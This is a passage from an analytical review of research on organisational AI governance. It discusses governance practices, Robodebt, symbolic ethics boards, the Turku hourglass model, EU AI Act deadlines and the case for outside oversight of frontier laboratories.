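| Ethics boards and similar roles | Experts from different fields could discuss a system and influence it | The boards lacked authority or started too late |
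| Explanations of AI decisions | Staff adapted them for different audiences | Staff without enough training could not act on them |

The training result matters most for the framework, because training is its standard relational practice. A course that teaches employees how to use a system can also persuade them to trust it. Managers at Companies A and B wanted this because employees were refusing to use the AI. In a welfare office, an employee who trusts the system too much may approve a wrong decision about someone's income. Counting course attendance would not distinguish between these cases.

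Expert involvement also depended on who had power. In the energy companies, domain experts led the projects. In many of the public agencies, technical teams decided how to design and assess the systems, and people with local knowledge had little influence. Involving children in the design of one project made the developers reflect on their work, but the project had no way to include the children's views in the final decisions. A survey would probably record "stakeholder involvement" in both settings.

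Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how bad the results can be. The government used averaged income to decide whether people had received too much in benefits. A casual worker who earned $2,600 in each of 13 two-week periods and nothing in the other 13 would average $1,300 per period, and so would appear to have had income while claiming benefits, even if every claim was honest. Comparing a few of these averages with payslips would have revealed the problem. Gagua and colleagues report that Australia had no AI-specific safeguards at the time and that officials responded only after a public backlash, when people had already suffered financially.

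Across the 21 studies, Gagua and colleagues counted 14 cases in which a measure improved accountability and 28 in which a measure led to accountability failures. These are not success rates, because one measure could have several results and researchers may prefer to study failures. The studies rarely explained why a measure had worked, so Gagua and colleagues often had to infer the reason. They present these explanations as plausible, not proven.

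A second review is more pessimistic. Peters, in *Responsible implementation of AI in government* (2026), examined 24 studies and concluded that much governance is symbolic, meaning that agencies create boards or adopt standards without giving them real influence over decisions. Eight of the studies described no concrete governance mechanism. Only ten reported how an AI project turned out, with nine partial successes and one failure.

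Peters also found that cultural resistance was a barrier in 18 studies and a lack of technical and ethical skills in 17, while institutional support helped in 17 and dedicated funding in 15. These counts support the practical list of antecedents from Schneider and colleagues more than Papagiannidis's three, which leave out money and skills. Strategic alignment also helped in 15 studies, although it had no significant effect on knowledge management in the Nordic survey. Both results could be right, since alignment might help an agency get a project approved without making its staff better at sharing knowledge.

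Peters's conclusion about symbolic governance needs some caution. Several of the 24 studies are themselves literature reviews or analyses of national strategies, which are unlikely to describe how an ethics board enforces its decisions. An agency may have enforcement that a paper doesn't mention. Her counts are also not entirely consistent, since she reports that 18 studies used ethical alignment as an evaluation criterion but that more than half of the 24 reported no criteria.

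The evidence also comes from a narrow set of countries. The two case studies are Norwegian, one survey is Nordic, and nine of the 21 studies that Gagua and colleagues reviewed are from Scandinavia. They found that explanations and public participation worked better where people already trusted the institutions involved, so the public in a country with less trust might ignore an ethics board copied from Finland.

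## The research agenda and the wider debate on governing AI

### Questions for later research

Norms about AI differ between countries, and Papagiannidis wants researchers to study how these norms become an organization's values, and how those values affect its principles for responsible AI. A single survey can't answer this, because it only records what people say they value at the time. Researchers would have to follow several companies through a shift in public opinion, such as a scandal over facial recognition, and read the minutes of management meetings about it. If a company rewrote its principles but kept approving the same projects, its values probably hadn't changed much. Papagiannidis also suggests that researchers define "AI ethics" according to cultural norms. These definitions might be easier to apply, but Amazon's recruiting tool could then count as ethical in a country where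 most people see nothing wrong with preferring male engineers.

He also asks how much transparency a given use requires, since explaining a system can make it less secure. If applicants learn that a screening tool rewards a certain phrase, they will all add it. An experiment could measure both the benefit and the harm of explanations. Researchers would give some recruiters no explanation of a score, others a one-sentence reason and others a full list of factors, then count how many planted errors each group catches. Separate volunteers would get the same explanations and try to raise their scores without becoming better qualified. The answer for recruitment might not hold for a hospital, so each use would need its own experiment.

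Involving users in development costs money, and Papagiannidis wants cheaper ways to learn what they need. A researcher could have similar project teams try a short survey, a few interviews or a standing panel, and compare the cost with the number of design changes each team made. Counting the changes matters because developers can listen to users and still be unable to act on what they hear, as happened in the public project that involved children.

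To detect bias, he recommends fairness metrics and tools such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit. Researchers could test a tool by planting a known bias in a dataset and seeing whether ordinary development teams find it. Some failures would have other causes, such as too little data. Suppose a model selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 equally qualified women. Even if it treated both groups alike, a gap of at least ten percentage points would occur by chance about one time in six. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same rates, that would happen less than once in 100,000 times. A small company may have too few applicants to distinguish bias from chance.

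The remaining question is how to make managers and staff outside IT more aware of AI ethics. A company could train a random half of its managers and check months later which managers had sent risky projects for review. A quiz would be a poor substitute, given the experiment in which reading a code of ethics had virtually no effect on people's decisions. Papagiannidis would also like to see research on reducing *algorithmic aversion*, people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm. Such studies should include some faulty systems, because a method that makes employees trust good advice may also make them trust bad advice.

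The thesis closes with a separate list of five broader directions, which include assessing AI's effects on society and the environment, comparing public and private forms of oversight, and governing virtual agents. These are closer to research fields than to questions. Papagiannidis acknowledges that the literature behind these directions was mostly Western, with no perspectives from China, India or Japan, and that he and his co-authors followed no specific protocol for recording and reporting what they found. Some topics that appear unstudied may therefore have been covered in research the review missed.

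### Two accounts from Turku

*Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022), by Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues at the University of Turku in Finland, describes governance as an hourglass. At the top is the organization's environment, which contains binding law, voluntary principles and pressure from stakeholders such as customers and investors. The narrow middle is the organization, which has to fit its use of AI to its strategy and values and decide how much risk to tolerate. At the bottom are the individual AI systems, with eight components of governance that range from data operations to compliance.

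A ban on sex discrimination, for example, enters the hourglass at the top. Management decides how large a difference between men's and women's results it will accept, and developers turn this limit into a test they run before each release. Information also has to travel back up so that management knows which systems exist and which failed the test. In the framework of Papagiannidis, Mikalef and Conboy, the limit would be structural and the test procedural. The hourglass adds the order of events, which makes it easier to see at which step a legal requirement was lost.

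The hourglass model also ties each component to a stage in a system's life. Six of the eight continue from design through to monitoring, while accountability comes mainly at the start, when the company names an owner for the system and for its algorithms. This seems too early to stop, because the owner may leave or the system may acquire a new use, as when a tool for forecasting electricity prices is later used to trade. The model also has no component for cooperation between developers and domain experts, though such cooperation mattered a great deal at the Norwegian energy companies. Mäntymäki and colleagues tested the model with one large Finnish financial company and checked it against the 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act, so these checks provide little evidence of how well it suits other industries or the Act as adopted.

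In the other account, a 2023 literature review titled *AI governance*, Birkstedt, Minkkinen and colleagues narrowed 1,071 search results to 68 papers and sorted them into four themes: technology, stakeholders and context, regulation, and processes. Only three of the papers were empirical studies, while four were literature reviews and 61 were conceptual. In 2021, when the search period ended, scholars were mostly telling companies what to do without having observed their practices. The 49 studies that Deng and colleagues counted from 2024 suggest that empirical work has grown since then.

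Birkstedt and colleagues were surprised that IT governance hardly appeared in the papers they reviewed. Papagiannidis, Mikalef and Conboy took their three categories from IT governance research, so the two reviews complement each other on this point. Birkstedt and colleagues pay more attention to power. The people who build a system often have little say over its specifications, and technical expertise is concentrated in a few large companies. They call for interviews, case studies and surveys, including surveys of outsiders such as members of civil society, whom the two surveys by Papagiannidis and his co-authors left out.

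Their practical proposal is an AI oversight unit inside each organization, comparable to the data protection officer that EU privacy law requires many organizations to appoint. The unit would lack that officer's legal protection. The law forbids an employer to dismiss the officer for doing the job, but a company can close a unit it set up voluntarily if it dislikes what the unit reports.

Both reviews concentrated on academic work. *Implementing AI Governance* (Khan, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 academic studies with 27 documents from companies, consultancies, standards bodies and other organizations. The academic studies tend to start from principles and concentrate on work before release, such as bias tests and "quality gates" that a model must pass. The practical documents focus more on policies and controls, and on work after release, such as monitoring, updates and backups.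 An organization that read only the academic studies might build a careful approval process but neglect the system once it was running.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the two literatures need each other. That is reasonable advice, but they also suggest that many organizations may govern only half of a system's life. Documents can't show this, because a consultancy's guide records what the consultancy recommends to clients, not what anyone does. The choice of documents was also fairly subjective, since the researchers asked experts which organizations to search and then left out purely technical and purely legal ones. The three Turku papers share several authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

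### Should responsibility start with the system?

In May 2025, a month before the journal issue that contained the review, Mikalef and Conboy published an editorial that seems to take a different approach. They wrote *Responsible AI starts with the artifact* (2025) with Alexander Benlian and Monideepa Tarafdar for the *European Journal of Information Systems*, and the "artifact" is the AI system itself. According to an unsigned reading note of the same title, the editorial argues that most research begins with principles such as transparency and then expects systems to conform to them. But current AI is inscrutable, keeps learning and acts with some autonomy, which the editorial calls "antithetical to some of the key principles of responsible AI". The editors therefore want researchers to begin with the characteristics of a particular system.

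The review starts from seven principles and looks for practices to carry them out, an approach that can miss the limits of the model itself. Suppose a company promises every rejected applicant the true reason for the decision, but its model can't supply one. A committee, a procedure or a training course won't change that. The company has to choose a simpler model, make a weaker promise or keep the decision with a person. Asking early what the model can explain would save it from setting up practices to meet a promise it can't keep.

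On most other points the editorial completes the review. Whether a system's inscrutability is acceptable depends on what the system does, such as recommending films or rejecting benefit claims. Someone has to make that judgment and have the authority to enforce it. The reading note similarly objects that the contrast between principles and artifacts may be a false choice, and adds that the editorial has no worked example.

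*Digital responsibility as responsible organizing* (Obwegeser, Peškova and colleagues, 2026) instead argues that many ethical failures with digital technology come from weak organization, such as unclear decision rights, incentives that favor speed, and too little monitoring after release. One of its examples is the American lawyers whom a judge sanctioned in June 2023 for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. The error was possible because language models can produce convincing falsehoods, but the brief reached the court because nobody had checked the citations. Either a more reliable model or a competent check would have prevented this, but the lawyers had control only over the check.

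Obwegeser and colleagues also argue that governance inside a single firm is no longer enough, because one company may train a model, another build a product on it and a third use the product. They want contracts and documentation that set out who must disclose an incident and who has the right to audit. To study this, a researcher would need to follow one system through all the companies involved, preferably for several years. Hardly any of the case studies behind the three categories did this.

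### What the EU AI Act requires

Contracts between companies are still voluntary, but the EU's AI Act makes some internal practices compulsory, though later than planned. The delay comes from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2027 to systems embedded in products. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the trade association Leaseurope (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems include those used in employment, education, law enforcement and border management, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains, so the rules will apply to résumé-screening tools from December 2027.

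According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponed duties are in the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Several resemble the review's three kinds of practices. A provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, must manage risks throughout the system's life and examine its data for possible bias. It must also keep a written quality management system that states the responsibilities of managers and other staff. A deployer, the organization that uses the system, must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority. That last duty is hard to meet with one kind of practice, because authority is structural, training is relational, and the overseer will also need a procedure for stepping in.

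Even under a binding law like the Act, turning a principle into a decision is difficult. The Act requires a provider to look for bias but doesn't specify whether to measure it by disparate impact or equal opportunity. Technical standards are supposed to help. Legislators postponed the rules partly because companies needed those standards first, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes. The postponement gave companies another 12 to 16 months.

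One amendment bears directly on the research agenda. To compare a model's results for different ethnic groups, a company needs data on people's ethnicity, and EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This allows some tests that a cautious legal department might have refused, but it also means collecting more sensitive data.

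### When the harm falls on outsiders

The three categories fit the companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier laboratories, about as well as they fit an energy company. Khan and colleagues list practices that include forecasts of a model's performance, from an Anthropic document, and guardrails against crossing "red lines", from an OpenAI one. Suppose a laboratory uses both, and its tests show that a new model is good at breaking into computer networks. Under the framework, a safety officer should have the power to delay the release (structural), staff should add safeguards and repeat the tests (procedural), and outside security experts should advise on what the tests missed (relational).

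Then a competitor announces a similar model, and the chief executive overrules the safety officer. The three categories don't identify anyone who could make the company wait. The board could, but it answers to investors who may also want the release.

The problem would remain even if everyone in the company were careful and well informed. Say releasing the model would earn $50 million, but there is a 1 percent chance that criminals use it to cause $10 billion of damage to hospitals and other companies. The expected damage is $100 million, twice the gain. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, its expected loss is $10 million, and the release is profitable. Hospitals that aren't customers can't protest by canceling a subscription. A company whose governance only has to serve its own objectives could approve this release without any procedural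 error.

The AI Act does address such cases for the most capable general-purpose models, because it requires their developers to assess and reduce risks to public safety and to society as a whole. According to Orrick, the Omnibus also gives a larger role to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces parts of the Act. The office can compel a company to comply, at least if the company wants to sell in Europe.

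There is still a good case for internal governance. Developers know their system better than a regulator does, and they can fix a fault the day they find it, while the Act's rules for high-risk systems will not apply until more than three years after the Act took effect. Heavy rules can also favor large companies that can afford compliance departments. Obwegeser and colleagues acknowledge this objection but argue that the depth of review should depend on how serious and how reversible the harm could be. Inspectors also cannot supervise every recruiter, and a law that requires human oversight achieves little if the person responsible for it has had no training and has no time.

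The case for binding oversight is that companies may not follow good practice when it is expensive. If a rule applies to every competitor, a company can no longer argue that waiting would only lose it the market. Such a rule also protects people the company has no reason to listen to. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches over shortfalls reported by its faulty Horizon accounting software. Horizon was not AI, but the people it harmed faced an institution that presumed the computer was right. Obwegeser and colleagues note that the later statutory inquiry involved the Post Office, government bodies and the supplier, Fujitsu, as well as those affected. A statutory inquiry can compel witnesses to testify, which no branch operator could do. But it came years too late for many of them, which is a reason to give outside bodies powers they can use before a system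 causes harm.

A company's own governance is probably enough for an internal demand forecast, since a bad forecast mostly harms the company itself. The argument for outside authority gets stronger as more of the harm falls on other people, and it is very strong for a model that could disable hospitals.

Birkstedt and colleagues point out that researchers know little about whether laws or voluntary rules work. Between December 2027 and August 2028, the AI Act's rules will bind stand-alone systems but not those embedded in products, so a difference-in-differences study could test their effect by comparing how errors and complaints change in the two groups. The comparison would be rough, because a recruiting tool and a medical device differ in many ways and some companies will comply early. But it would measure what happens to the people the systems are used on, which the surveys of managers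 did not.
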